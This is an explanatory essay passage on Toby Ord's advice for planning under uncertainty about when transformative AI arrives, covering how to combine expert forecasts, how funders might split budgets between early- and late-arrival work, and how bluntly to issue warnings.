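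Ord suggests that when three experts disagree, a reasonable approach is to mix their forecasts by taking the arithmetic mean of their probabilities for each year. For planning, this has an advantage over using the geometric mean. Suppose one expert expects a technology in 2030 and another in 2050, each with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of three years. Mixing their forecasts gives two peaks, one around each date. Taking the geometric mean for each year and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives a single peak in 2040, a date that both experts consider extremely unlikely. A government that planned for 2040 would be unprepared if the first expert was right and ten years early if the second was.

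Ord wants people to plan for the whole range of dates. He compares a minister who picks a convenient one to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty would be just as bad, because by the time it comes, it will probably be too late to do much. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect slow projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, so on his figures it has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late and keeps 80% of its expected value.

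This advice rules out planning for only one date, but it doesn't determine how a funder should divide a budget. Suppose some work helps only if transformative AI arrives within five years, other work helps only if it arrives later, and each doubling of spending on either kind adds a fixed amount of value. If both kinds are equally valuable when they help, a funder who thinks early arrival has a 20% chance should spend 20% of the budget on the early work. If the early work would be three times as valuable, because the world would be less prepared, that share rises to 43%. If the funder also puts the chance of early arrival at 50%, it rises to 75%. Funders with these three views would all be planning across a wide range of dates, as Ord recommends, but they would still disagree about how to spend most of the money.

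Ord recognises some of these trade-offs. He notes that work done now may be worth more because so few people are doing it, and he guesses that, after taking AI into account, the best project lasting five to ten years would still be the best about half the time. Other choices, such as how bluntly to warn people, are harder to divide than a budget. He advises people who take late dates seriously to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI took longer to arrive. But if AI is coming soon, a government may need a blunt warning now, and the people who give it will look foolish if AI has not arrived by the date they gave.
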